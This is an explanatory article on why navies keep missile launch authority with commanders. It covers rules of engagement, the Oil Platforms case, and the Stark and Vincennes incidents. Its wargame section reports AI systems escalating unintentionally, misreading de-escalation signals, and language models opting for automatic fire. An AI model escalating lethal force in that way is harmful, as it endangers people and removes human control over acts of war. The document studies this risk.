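# Why navies keep missile launch decisions with commanders and not software

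## Who decides to fire on a warship, and who answers for it

In most navies, the authority to launch a missile from a warship belongs to its commanding officer, also called the captain. The captain can decide personally, delegate the decision to an officer on watch, or set conditions in advance under which the ship's combat system fires automatically. Navies have used automatic fire for decades, mainly against missiles that arrive too fast for people to discuss them. An officer still turns on the automatic mode and chooses its settings, and the navy holds the captain accountable for the result.

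A mistaken launch can kill an airliner's passengers or start a war, and launching too late can mean losing the ship. Computers already do much of the work leading up to the decision. Faster missiles, better artificial intelligence and uncrewed ships have raised the question of how much more of that work computers should do. Much of what outsiders know concerns American ships, because the US Navy has published a good deal about how its crews decide.

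### The command team

Officers direct a warship's fighting from its combat information centre, a room of consoles where sailors turn information from radars, sonar, radio receivers and lookouts into advice for the captain. Captains have to sleep, so a tactical action officer stands watch there. *Division Officer Training*, an undated US Navy information sheet for junior officers, describes this officer as the captain's representative for the use of weapons and the defence of the ship. The captain designates the officer in writing. The captain usually also gives the officer weapons release authority, which is the power to decide to fire, though someone else presses the firing key.

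*Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models an eleven-person air defence team aboard a cruiser with Aegis, the American combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Calfee and Rowe built the model from interviews with five specialists. The cruiser also runs the defence of a whole group of ships, so some of the eleven work for the group. On a destroyer defending itself, the posts below matter most.

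| Post | Work during an air attack | Power over weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding officer | Directs the fight when present | Decides to fire, or delegates the decision |
| Tactical action officer | Weighs the evidence and leads the ship's defence | Orders weapons release if the captain has delegated it |
| Anti-air warfare coordinator | Directs detection and manages identification | Carries out engagement orders |
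| Identification supervisor | Challenges unknown aircraft; queries and warns them on order | None |
| Electronic warfare supervisor | Matches radar signals to known aircraft and missiles | Starts countermeasures on order |
| Radar systems controller | Runs the main radar | None |
| Missile systems supervisor | Operates the missiles and the close-in gun | Fires, but only under orders |

The tactical action officer has to follow several channels of information, none of which feeds into another. *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants* (Iversen and DiVita, 2019) lists the Aegis display on its own terminal, a handset for voices inside the ship, a chat program for other ships, several web pages of command data, and a radio circuit. Iversen and DiVita, who worked at a Navy research centre, warned that this flow can overwhelm the officer in combat, and they wanted to find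 the bottlenecks where artificial intelligence would help. They also noted that fleet exercises usually present one or two threats at a time, while a capable enemy might send five or six together. The Navy therefore had little data on how well its crews would cope with a heavy attack, which makes it hard to say whether software would do better.

### One engagement, step by step

*Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, part of a US Navy training manual for the sailors who run weapons radars, describes a single engagement from the tactical action officer's point of view. The officer's ship is a cruiser about 300 nautical miles off an unfriendly country called Nation Q at two in the morning. The group commander has set the warning status to Yellow, which means that hostilities are probable. The steps would be much the same on an Aegis destroyer.

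First, a passive receiver picks up a radar signal from the direction of Nation Q, and a computer compares it with a library of known radars. The tactical action officer tells the captain. Moments later, the long-range search radar detects a faint echo, which gives the distance. The watch needs no new permission for these steps, though the group's orders may restrict when ships can transmit.

The computer does most of the tracking. Another radar measures an aircraft's height, and successive positions give its course and speed. NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the US Navy's ships, describes how Aegis merges data from several sensors into one track file, so the crew sees one aircraft instead of three.

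Identification depends more on people. The ship sends a coded electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically and airliners answer in a different mode. Watch officers also consider the aircraft's origin, course, speed, height and radar activity. Calfee and Rowe combined these clues into a weighted score and based its thresholds on their specialists' advice and the practice of operating forces. An aircraft that scores 460 is classed as neutral at threat level White, suspect at Yellow and hostile at Red. The weights also change with the threat level, so a commander's opinion of how dangerous the day is affects how every contact is classified.

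Next, if there is time and a superior orders it, the identification supervisor asks the aircraft to identify itself and later warns it to turn away. In one setting of Calfee and Rowe's simulation, the query goes out when the aircraft is 30 nautical miles from the ship and the warning when it is 20 miles away. An aircraft flying at 500 knots covers those ten miles in 72 seconds and is overhead less than two and a half minutes after the warning. The specialists thought a cautious officer might spend up to 30 seconds on one decision. In the training manual's scenario, the crew sends no warning.

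As the aircraft nears the range at which it could launch a cruise missile, its radar stops searching and locks on to a single target, a sign that a launch is imminent. The tactical action officer concludes from this that the aircraft has shown hostile intent, tells the team, and selects a surface-to-air missile. The officer also informs the group's anti-air warfare commander, who declares an attack in progress. If the captain were in the room, the tactical action officer would normally recommend a response and the captain would decide.

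The computer has meanwhile calculated where the missile and aircraft will meet, and the officer hears that the weapon has locked on. The officer then authorises "batteries release". This is weapons release, the point at which a person approves the use of lethal force. On that order, the missile systems supervisor fires. The missile flies at more than twice the speed of sound while the ship sends it corrections, and a fuse detonates the warhead close to the target.

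To assess a shot, the crew checks whether the radar track has fallen into the sea and the aircraft's transmissions have stopped. After a miss, the crew can fire again. Calfee and Rowe gave each simulated missile a 70 per cent chance of hitting and allowed two shots at a target, then two more. If the shots are independent, at least one of the first two hits 91 per cent of the time, and at least one of the four hits about 99 per cent of the time. On a real ship, NAVSEA says, Aegis can compress the whole process into seconds, with operators still selecting the weapon.

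The quality of the decision depends on the whole team as well as the officer who gives the order. In the simulation, the tactical action officer's error rate changed by 67 per cent on average when that officer went from fully rested to exhausted. Yet a tired expert working with rested beginners did better on nearly every measure than a rested beginner working with exhausted experts. Calfee and Rowe based the software on specialists' estimates, so these results reflect what experienced sailors believe about fatigue and are weaker evidence of how crews behave.

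### Rules of engagement and hostile intent

The officer in the manual could fire because the aircraft had shown hostile intent, a term from the rules of engagement. These rules are orders from higher authority on when and against whom a commander may use force. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), which the US Army's legal school publishes for military lawyers, gives them three purposes: to pass down guidance on force from the President and the Secretary of Defense, to control the move from peace to war, and to help with planning. The second purpose matters a great deal at sea, where a captain may meet another country's forces in peacetime and have no time to ask anyone ashore.

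The US standing rules of engagement, issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in June 2005 and since released with many redactions (Department of Defense, 2023), give commanders both the right and the obligation to defend their units. A commander may fire in self-defence in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Both terms also cover force, or the threat of it, that would stop US forces from doing their job. Commanders at any level may judge that an attack is imminent from what they know at the time, and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

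If time and circumstances permit, a commander should also warn the other side and let it withdraw. The commander may use more force than the attacker did, but no more than the situation requires. Only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise a captain to defend designated foreign forces or foreign nationals.

Once the proper authority has declared an enemy force hostile, a captain no longer has to wait for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent before attacking its ships and aircraft. The captain only has to establish whose they are, which is much easier for a computer to determine than what a pilot is about to do.

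Hostile intent is hard to define in writing. The Department of Defense withheld most of its examples from the maritime part of the rules but left in a caution: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." It also listed possibilities that a commander should consider before firing at an aircraft. The aircraft may be civilian, or hard to identify by eye or by electronics. It may be carrying a defector, or it may be lost, in distress, hijacked or a drone with no crew. Several of these possibilities concern a pilot's situation or purpose, which radar does not measure. An officer has to infer them, often from what has happened in the region that week.

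### How the captain delegates

A captain who delegates weapons release has to make sure the watch knows what he or she would want, usually through battle orders, the captain's standing instructions for fighting the ship. In *Battle Orders*, a US Navy teaching slide, instructors ask future captains how much latitude they plan to give the tactical action officer over weapons release. A companion slide with the same title sets the standard that everyone should discuss the orders until there is "no doubt as to the CO's intentions in battle". Captains can also include planned responses, so that the watch reacts without asking if a contact behaves in a certain way. Such an instruction is close to a program, and crews enter similar rules, called doctrine statements, into Aegis.

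Weapons control orders set how sure crews across a force must be of a target's identity before they fire. Under *weapons free*, crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under *weapons hold*, they may fire only in self-defence or when specifically ordered to. The captain keeps the right of self-defence under all three orders.

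American naval commanders also delegate through what the Navy calls command by negation. The commander of a group of ships puts one subordinate in charge of air defence and another in charge of hunting submarines. Each announces what he or she is about to do and goes ahead unless the commander objects. This suits fast fighting spread over hundreds of miles, where waiting for approval could lose the battle and the radio may not work. Somebody supervising an automatic weapon is in a similar position to the group commander, with a veto and little time to use it. Unlike the weapon, however, a subordinate officer can be asked to justify the choice afterwards and can lose a career over it.

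### What the captain answers for

Captains who delegate the decision to fire remain responsible for it. The Department of the Navy's *The Commanding Officer* (2002), a chapter of US Navy Regulations, calls a captain's responsibility for the ship "absolute", unless a competent authority has relieved the captain of some or all of it or the regulations provide otherwise. Captains may delegate authority to subordinates, but this does not remove their own responsibility.

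The British rule is older and, in its early form, narrower. The Royal Navy's *The Queens Regulations and the Admiralty Instructions* of 1861 makes the captain "responsible for the safe conducting and steering of the Ship", while a specialist, the Master, navigates under the captain's direction. The passage concerns rocks and shoals rather than weapons, but it divides the work in the same way, because the captain answers for where the ship ends up even though an expert navigates.

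A navy can discipline a captain for a subordinate's mistake, even one that went against the captain's orders. Pyle (2019), in *The Culture of Command*, calls this rule "responsibility of command" and distinguishes it from "command responsibility", a doctrine of international criminal law that makes superiors liable for subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. Pyle, a Navy lawyer, would apply the naval rule to machines' decisions too, and disagrees with those who see a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed when a machine has chosen its own target.

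### In, on and out of the loop

Arguments about automatic weapons usually turn on where the human stands in relation to a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) draws its definitions from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- **Human in the loop:** a person selects each target or specific group of targets, and the weapon engages only those.
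- **Human on the loop:** the weapon can select and engage targets, while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** once someone has activated it, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human action.

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person chooses its target, however sophisticated the weapon is. A "fire and forget" missile therefore qualifies, even though it steers itself for the whole flight. These definitions have critics, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update.

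Navies accept a great deal of automation. Computers on their ships detect and track aircraft, help to identify them, calculate the intercept and guide the missile. Some ships can also fire automatically. Calfee and Rowe describe an Aegis setting called Auto-Special, for a fast missile that is already very close, which makes the ship fire at any contact that meets specifications people have entered. A captain who turns this on has decided in advance to fire on any such contact.

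Navies resist software that starts an engagement when no officer has chosen the target or set the conditions. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not prohibit such weapons, so the resistance must have other causes, including the way navies treat their captains. One practical reason, according to Calfee and Rowe, is that geography, weather and tactics vary so widely that air defence needs human judgement and would be dangerous to automate fully. They did not test that claim, and their paper opens with USS Stark and USS Vincennes, where air defence went badly wrong with people in charge.

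## The mining of USS Samuel B. Roberts: when an attack at sea is an act of war

A common argument for leaving missile launches to officers is that a launch can be an act of war, and no software should be able to commit a country to war. The mining of an American frigate in 1988 is a good test of this argument. Nobody was controlling the mine that damaged the ship, but the United States responded with force, and an international court later examined whether it had the right to.

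### The mine and the American response

Iran and Iraq went to war in September 1980, and from 1984 the fighting spread to merchant shipping in the Persian Gulf. Kuwait asked outside powers for protection. The United States put eleven Kuwaiti ships under its own flag and in July 1987 began to escort them. This background comes from *Case Concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states.

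On 14 April 1988, USS Samuel B. Roberts was returning to Bahrain from one of these escort missions when it struck a mine in international waters. The blast injured ten sailors, one of them seriously. *When Heritage Meets Initiative* (Cox, 2019) describes how the crew saved the ship as it burned and slowly sank. Cox, who directs the US Navy's history command, treats it as fact that Iran laid the mine deliberately. It was a moored contact mine, which floats on a cable anchored to the seabed and explodes when a hull touches it. Whoever laid it chose the stretch of water but could not control which ship it would hit.

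Over the next few days, Belgian, Dutch and American crews found more mines nearby. The United States reported that their serial numbers matched those of other Iranian mines, including some that American forces had found aboard the Iranian vessel Iran Ajr the year before.

On 18 April the US Navy attacked two Iranian offshore oil complexes, Salman and Nasr, as part of Operation Praying Mantis. At Salman, two destroyers and a supply ship radioed a warning shortly before 8 a.m. Some of the Iranians began to leave and others opened fire. The Americans shelled the complex, boarded some of its platforms and blew them up. At Nasr, three warships and several helicopters almost completely destroyed the central platform. According to the court, Iran also lost two frigates and a number of other vessels and aircraft in the operation.

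The government in Washington, not the captain of the Roberts, decided how to respond to the mining. It had four days to look for evidence and choose targets. It then wrote to the UN Security Council that Iran had laid the mines in lanes it knew American ships used, intending to damage or sink them, and that the United States had acted in self-defence.

### From acts of war to armed attacks

The term "act of war" comes from an older body of law, under which a state could lawfully go to war, and an injury such as an attack on one of its warships gave it a reason. The UN Charter of 1945 changed this. Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force against another state. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and requires the defending state to report its actions. Politicians still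 use the term, and insurers still write the idea into their policies, but a lawyer advising a government would ask whether there had been a use of force and, if so, whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

The UN Charter does not define "armed attack". The nearest official text is the Definition of Aggression, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974 to guide the Security Council. Its list of aggressive acts includes an attack by one state's armed forces on the "land, sea or air forces, or marine and air fleets" of another, whether or not anyone has declared war. An attack on a warship can therefore count even outside its own country's waters. It is less clear whether an attack on a single merchant ship counts, because the text refers to fleets. The definition also lets the Security Council decide that an incident was too minor to be aggression.

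The court set a similar threshold in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. It distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave ones, such as a mere frontier incident. A lesser use of force is still illegal, but on this view the state that suffers it may not invoke Article 51 to respond with force.

The United States rejects the gravity threshold and holds, in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. William Taft, the State Department lawyer who represented the United States in the Oil Platforms case, argued in 2004 that a gravity threshold would encourage small attacks, because the attacker would know that the victim could not lawfully respond. The argument for the threshold is that it stops small incidents from growing into wars.

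American rules of engagement reflect the American view, because they don't require a hostile act to reach any minimum scale before a captain may fire. This makes it easier for a US captain to defend the ship. But if other navies follow the same reasoning, they can also more easily answer a single mistaken American missile with force.

### What the court decided

Iran sued in 1992 over the two platform attacks of April 1988 and an earlier one in October 1987. The United States had carried out the earlier attack after a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag. The court could hear the dispute only because the two countries had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1955. The treaty made an exception for measures necessary to protect a country's essential security interests, and the court used the law on self-defence to interpret that exception.

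The United States therefore had to show that Iran was responsible for attacks on it, that these were grave enough to be armed attacks, that its response was necessary and proportionate, and that the platforms were legitimate military targets. The judges found by fourteen votes to two that the United States had not justified its actions, according to the court's press release, *Oil Platforms* (2003).

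The main difficulty in the Roberts case was evidence. Both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time, so proof that Iran had laid mines elsewhere did not show who had laid the one that the Roberts struck. The ICJ called the matching serial numbers "highly suggestive but not conclusive". It then left open whether "the mining of a single military vessel" could be enough to trigger the right of self-defence, and naval lawyers remember the case for this remark. The remark is cautious and the court did not apply it, but it suggests that an attack need not be large to trigger that right, at least when the victim is a warship.

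Even with better evidence, the United States would probably have lost on proportionality. The court compared Praying Mantis as a whole with the damage to one ship, which had not sunk and had lost no crew. It also doubted that the attacks were necessary, because the United States had complained to Iran many times about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. In the October attack, the Navy had destroyed a platform outside the original plan as a "target of opportunity", and the court counted this against the United States too.

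The court also rejected Iran's claim for compensation, because the treaty protected trade between the two countries and none of the platforms was contributing to that trade, in the treaty's sense, when the Americans attacked. Some were under repair, and by April 1988 an American embargo had stopped direct imports of Iranian oil. The court rejected the American counter-claim as well. It could have started with the trade question, but it explained that it took self-defence first because the original dispute had been about the use of force.

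### Does the law require a human to release the weapon?

The argument from acts of war to human control is rarely written out in full. A reasonable version has four premises:

1. When a warship launches a missile, the launch is legally an act of its state.
2. The state whose ship or aircraft the missile hits may treat the launch as an armed attack and respond with force.
3. Only a person whom the state has authorised to use force should take a decision with such consequences.
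4. An officer deciding at the moment of launch will make fewer disastrous mistakes than software acting on conditions set earlier.

If all four are true, an officer should approve each launch.

Under settled law, a missile launch by a navy is an act of the state. The rules on state responsibility, set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, treat the conduct of any state organ, including a navy, as the state's own. This holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, so a government remains responsible if a captain ignores orders. The rules contain no exception for machines. A state is responsible for the automatic weapons its navy uses, much as Iran would have been responsible for the mine if the United States had proved that Iran laid it. Because this responsibility is the same whether an officer or software launches the missile,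 it gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

It is less certain whether the other state may respond with force. That depends on the gravity of the attack, proof of who was responsible, and perhaps the attacker's intention. The ICJ observed that a missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could not have been aimed at the Sea Isle City in particular, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. It also noted that nobody had shown that the mine that damaged another tanker, the Bridgeton, was meant for that ship or for American vessels in general. Taft objected to this reasoning too, with some justification, since it seems to favour a state that attacks indiscriminately.

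If intention does matter, a launch by faulty software is harder to class as an armed attack than a launch by an officer who misread a radar screen, because the officer at least meant to fire at something. A government whose software had fired could truthfully say that nobody had meant to attack anyone, but the other government would have to believe it, with little means of checking during a crisis. Governments do sometimes accept such explanations. Eleven months before the Roberts hit the mine, an Iraqi aircraft killed 37 sailors aboard USS Stark, and the United States accepted Iraq's account that it was an error. The legal classification also comes too late to help a captain, who has to worry about what the other government will believe that week. The United States responded to the mine in four days, and the court ruled fifteen years later.

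The premise about authority is a view about good government that many people would share, but it does not require an officer to approve each shot. A captain who switches on an automatic mode also has the state's authority to use force, as does the admiral who allows it. Neither the Charter nor the judgment sets a rule for how a state should make the decision to fire. The court held that the test of necessity is "strict and objective", with no room for discretion, so an officer's honest belief that firing was necessary would not have saved the American case.

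A state does benefit legally from being able to explain an attack. It has to report to the Security Council and may later have to show what it knew about the target and why it chose that target. An officer can give reasons, though people often remember combat poorly. Software can record its inputs exactly, but that record may not explain why the software classified a contact as it did. This is a reason to demand good records from both officers and software.

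The argument still depends on the claim that officers make fewer disastrous mistakes than software. International law makes a wrong launch more serious, but equally so whether an officer or software makes it, which is a reason to give the decision to whichever errs less often. The Charter doesn't establish which that is, and the answer may well differ between a clear day in mid-ocean and a crowded strait.

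Comparing average error rates also leaves out how errors spread. One captain's misjudgement usually affects only one ship. A fault in software that runs on every ship in a group could make several of them fire at once, which another government would find much harder to accept as an accident. A larger salvo is also more likely to meet the gravity threshold for an armed attack. The risk of simultaneous launches seems a better reason for caution than the fact that a launch is an act of the state.

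### Defensive fire and fire in wartime

The argument is weakest for fire against an incoming missile. A ship can shoot down a missile without knowing who launched it. The other side has already used force, and destroying the missile kills nobody if it has been correctly identified. In his separate opinion in the Oil Platforms case, Judge Simma wrote that a state may take proportionate defensive measures even against attacks below the Article 51 threshold. On this view, a ship can defend itself on the spot without its government having to show that an armed attack has taken place.

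Retaliation differs from defensive fire. Before Operation Praying Mantis, the United States had to establish who had laid the mine, decide whether to respond with force, and choose targets related to the attack. None of those tasks belongs to a ship's combat system, and few belong to its captain. The Roberts case is therefore good evidence for political control over retaliation and offensive strikes, but much weaker evidence for requiring an officer to approve each defensive shot.

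The label "defensive" can be misleading, though, because a system built to protect a ship may fire at a crewed boat or aircraft as well as at a missile. If it fires on a boat by mistake, it kills people who were not attacking anyone, and calling the system defensive will do little to placate their government.

Once two states are fighting each other, a further missile at an enemy warship no longer risks starting a war between them, so each launch matters much less politically. The laws of war still restrict whom a ship may attack, and the overall campaign must still be lawful. The practical case for autonomy also grows, because an enemy will try to cut communications. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons for places where jamming makes human control impossible. Communications underwater are poor even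 without jamming. The Atlantic Council, which ran a two-day war game in 2026 on long-range autonomous undersea vehicles around Taiwan, points out that commanders cannot redirect these vehicles as quickly as they can redirect aerial drones.

Even during a war, an attack at sea can bring in another country. When the Roberts struck a mine in 1988, the United States was neutral in the war between Iran and Iraq. It accused Iran of more than 200 attacks on neutral shipping, and Iran blamed Iraq. Both countries were using mines against each other, and the mine that hit the Roberts drew American forces into combat with Iran. A war around Taiwan would also take place among neutral merchant ships, and a mistaken missile launch could widen it.

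### What war games have found

No war is known to have been started by naval software, so researchers have used wargames to study how such a crisis might go. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, draws on a wargame whose forces included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve to the other side by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. The report warns that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially an opponent's attempts to de-escalate. The study is exploratory, and one game can show that escalation could happen this way but not how likely it is.

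In a larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each advising the US President in a scenario set near Taiwan. Small vessels of China's maritime militia were crowding a carrier group, whose commander wanted to use a new AI system that linked the defences of all the ships. The system could either fire by itself or leave the final decision to a person. According to the briefing, it was 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat when it fired by itself, because it could engage targets faster.

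In the first move, the teams recommended orders for using the system. They could let the AI choose targets and fire, let it choose targets while a person fired, or keep both decisions with people, and they could combine these with orders to hold fire. The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests and told others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied the crew's level of training. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the human teams. A sample of 48 teams could easily miss a modest effect, but it is still surprising that such a large gap in accuracy had no detectable effect.

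The gap would matter a great deal at sea. The scenario has hundreds of incidents in three days. If there were 300, and the system assessed one vessel in each, it would make about three wrong assessments at 99 per cent accuracy and about 90 at 70 per cent. Not every wrong assessment would lead to a shot, and some would be missed threats. But even at 99 per cent accuracy, the system would probably make at least one error before the crisis ended, and so would a tired watch officer who was equally accurate.

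In the second move, the President has approved the system regardless of the team's advice. A destroyer opens fire on the militia vessels and causes heavy casualties, and the players learn that the system did not perform as intended. For some teams, China then declares the seas around Taiwan its internal waters and moves to control the island's airspace. For others, it protests but calls for calm, and its vessels withdraw from around the carrier group. China's response affected what the players chose, and so did their earlier choices. The probability of aggressive action in the second move was 94 per cent after aggressive action in the first and 65 per cent after de-escalatory action. "Aggressive" is a broad category that includes deterrence and gathering foreign intelligence.

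The game has important limits as evidence about who should fire. The researchers scripted the misfire, so the game cannot show how often one would happen. Every team faced an AI error, and none faced the same deaths after an officer's mistake, so the game also cannot show whether a software error is more dangerous politically than a human one. The researchers classed both automatic fire and firing under full human control as aggressive, so the scores do not distinguish between them.

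Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models simulate the teams, with 80 games for each set-up. Adding the President's instructions, which put American lives first and avoiding escalation last, made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels and to put the defences on full automatic. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less inclined to hold fire but did not choose those two options more often. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change any model's choices. All three models are now several generations old, so their choices are weak evidence about the judgement of current systems. But because they responded differently to the same instructions, a navy could not assume that a new version of a model would treat its orders as the last one did.

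The Hoover Institution at Stanford, where some of these researchers work, has continued to run games of this kind. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing one in autumn 2025 with political staffers and China specialists. In the game, an AI-enabled defensive system sets off a crisis that gets out of control. This is a journalist's account of a scripted scenario, so it cannot show how likely such a crisis is.

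*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports less worrying results from randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI and found that this was unlikely to change how they saw the risk of escalation. This does not contradict RAND's finding, because CSIS tested whether people become more alarmed when a rival has AI, while the trouble in RAND's game came from machines acting faster than people could follow.

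In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let AI players run both sides of a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. They concluded that we do not yet know where AI escalation comes from. Their game was not set at sea and was more about national decisions than firing one ship's weapons, but a navy that wanted software to judge hostile intent would face the same problem.

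Some of the danger could be reduced without settling who launches the missiles. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game about uncrewed vessels in a future crisis, developed by Shugart, a retired submarine commander, and Schneider, who directs Hoover's war-gaming programme and worked on the carrier-group experiment. Shugart had found that existing agreements on safe conduct at sea either cover only vessels with crews or require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as posting lookouts around the clock. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, recommends amending the agreements between the United States and China as part of a set of rules for uncrewed vessels.

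## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: two captains and opposite errors

The case for having an officer approve each launch depends on officers making fewer disastrous mistakes than software. The best-known evidence of how officers perform comes from two American warships in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of USS Stark, a frigate, held fire while an Iraqi jet attacked, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the captain of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner he mistook for a fighter, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy punished the captain of Stark and cleared the captain of Vincennes.

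### Stark: eight minutes from radar contact to impact

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal investigation of the attack on Stark. The U.S. Navy (2018) released his report with its opinions blacked out, but his findings of fact give a timeline accurate to about a minute.

Stark's officers had reason to watch Iraqi aircraft. Iraq was attacking ships to cut Iran's oil revenue. When Stark joined the American force in the region, briefers warned that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The rules of engagement included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The day before the attack on Stark, its captain, Glenn Brindel, went to a briefing that covered two recent Iraqi attack flights.

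On the evening of 17 May, another American ship was relaying reports of an Iraqi Mirage F-1 flying south over the Gulf. At about 8:15 Brindel stopped in the combat information centre and told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch the jet closely. At 8:55 he asked from the bridge why his ship did not yet have it on radar. A couple of minutes later he went to his cabin.

Stark's radar picked up the jet at about 9:01. At 9:03, when it was 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked to send it a radio warning, and Moncrief answered "No, wait". He expected the jet to fly past, and the watch got ready to collect data for the report they would have to file. At 9:05 the jet turned towards the ship, but nobody in the room noticed. It was 32.5 miles away, within the nominal 38-mile range of its Exocet missiles.

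The pilot fired his first missile at about 9:07. In the same minute Moncrief saw the new course, ordered a warning and sent for the captain, who did not answer in his cabin and was not on the bridge. An ensign went to take over the unmanned weapons control console, but had to ask the executive officer to move. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had come in on an administrative matter and was sitting there. The pilot fired again at 9:08. A technician heard the jet's radar lock on to the ship, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. In the Navy's training scenario, that sound convinces the officer to fire.

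In the last two minutes, the crew sent two radio warnings, armed the decoy launchers and locked a fire control radar on to the jet. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but nobody told Moncrief. The first missile hit at 9:09 and the second about half a minute later. The first did not explode but did more damage because it carried burning propellant deeper into the ship. Besides the 37 dead, the attack wounded 21 sailors, according to Crane (2019) in *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*.

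Stark never fired a weapon or launched a decoy. Its last defence was Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, but it was in stand-by for the whole attack. The technician who operated it had left for the toilet at 8:50 without telling Moncrief. A badly connected wire had sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests, and the crew had not test-fired it since 22 March. Brindel believed the ship was on Yellow alert, while Moncrief and others on watch believed it was on White, a lower state.

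Sharp concluded that the combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended the ship without its having to take the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But Brindel complained that the ship's radars and electronics "did not function as advertised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The faulty wire leaves some doubt about whether Phalanx would have stopped both missiles, but it does not explain why the crew sent no warning when the jet was 43 miles away.

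Sharp's board recommended courts-martial for Brindel and Moncrief, but after both men accepted responsibility, the Navy reprimanded them instead. Both left the service. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that Admiral Kelso, who decided the matter, seems to have been lenient partly because the two officers had helped save the burning ship. The Navy handled the executive officer's case separately because the allegations against him were less serious.

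In a similar attack in July 2006, Hezbollah fired an anti-ship missile from the Lebanese shore and hit an Israeli corvette, INS Hanit, killing four sailors. The ship's automatic defences were switched off because the Israeli navy did not expect Hezbollah to have such a missile.

Both cases support automatic fire against missiles. People had judged an attack unlikely and left their fastest weapon in a mode that kept it from responding. A gun in automatic mode could have fired even if Moncrief had not noticed the turn and the technician was out of his seat.

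They are much weaker evidence for letting software fire at aircraft. Iraqi jets had flown two attack missions over the Gulf that morning, and the United States was not at war with Iraq. A program set to shoot any armed jet that came within Exocet range would sooner or later have killed an Iraqi pilot who was looking for a tanker to attack.

### Vincennes: the seven minutes

The attack on Stark changed the orders given to later ships in the Gulf. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later explained that commanders there received revised rules of engagement stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. His comments appear with the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry.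 Fogarty had better evidence than Sharp because Aegis had taped its radar data and most of the operators' button presses.

Captain Will Rogers of Vincennes had several reasons to expect trouble on 3 July 1988. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and intelligence officers had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. That morning, small Iranian gunboats fired at the ship's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13, Iranian time. The crew said in radio warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), an oral history by American diplomats, places it in Iranian territorial waters.

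Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late, at 10:17, on a short flight to Dubai. Its route passed almost directly over the fighting. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what the crew did.

| Iranian time | Distance and altitude that Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | Labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
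| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | Tracked the contact from several consoles |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Sent the first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the force commander that Vincennes would fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Held fire and pointed a fire control radar at the aircraft |
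| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired two missiles |

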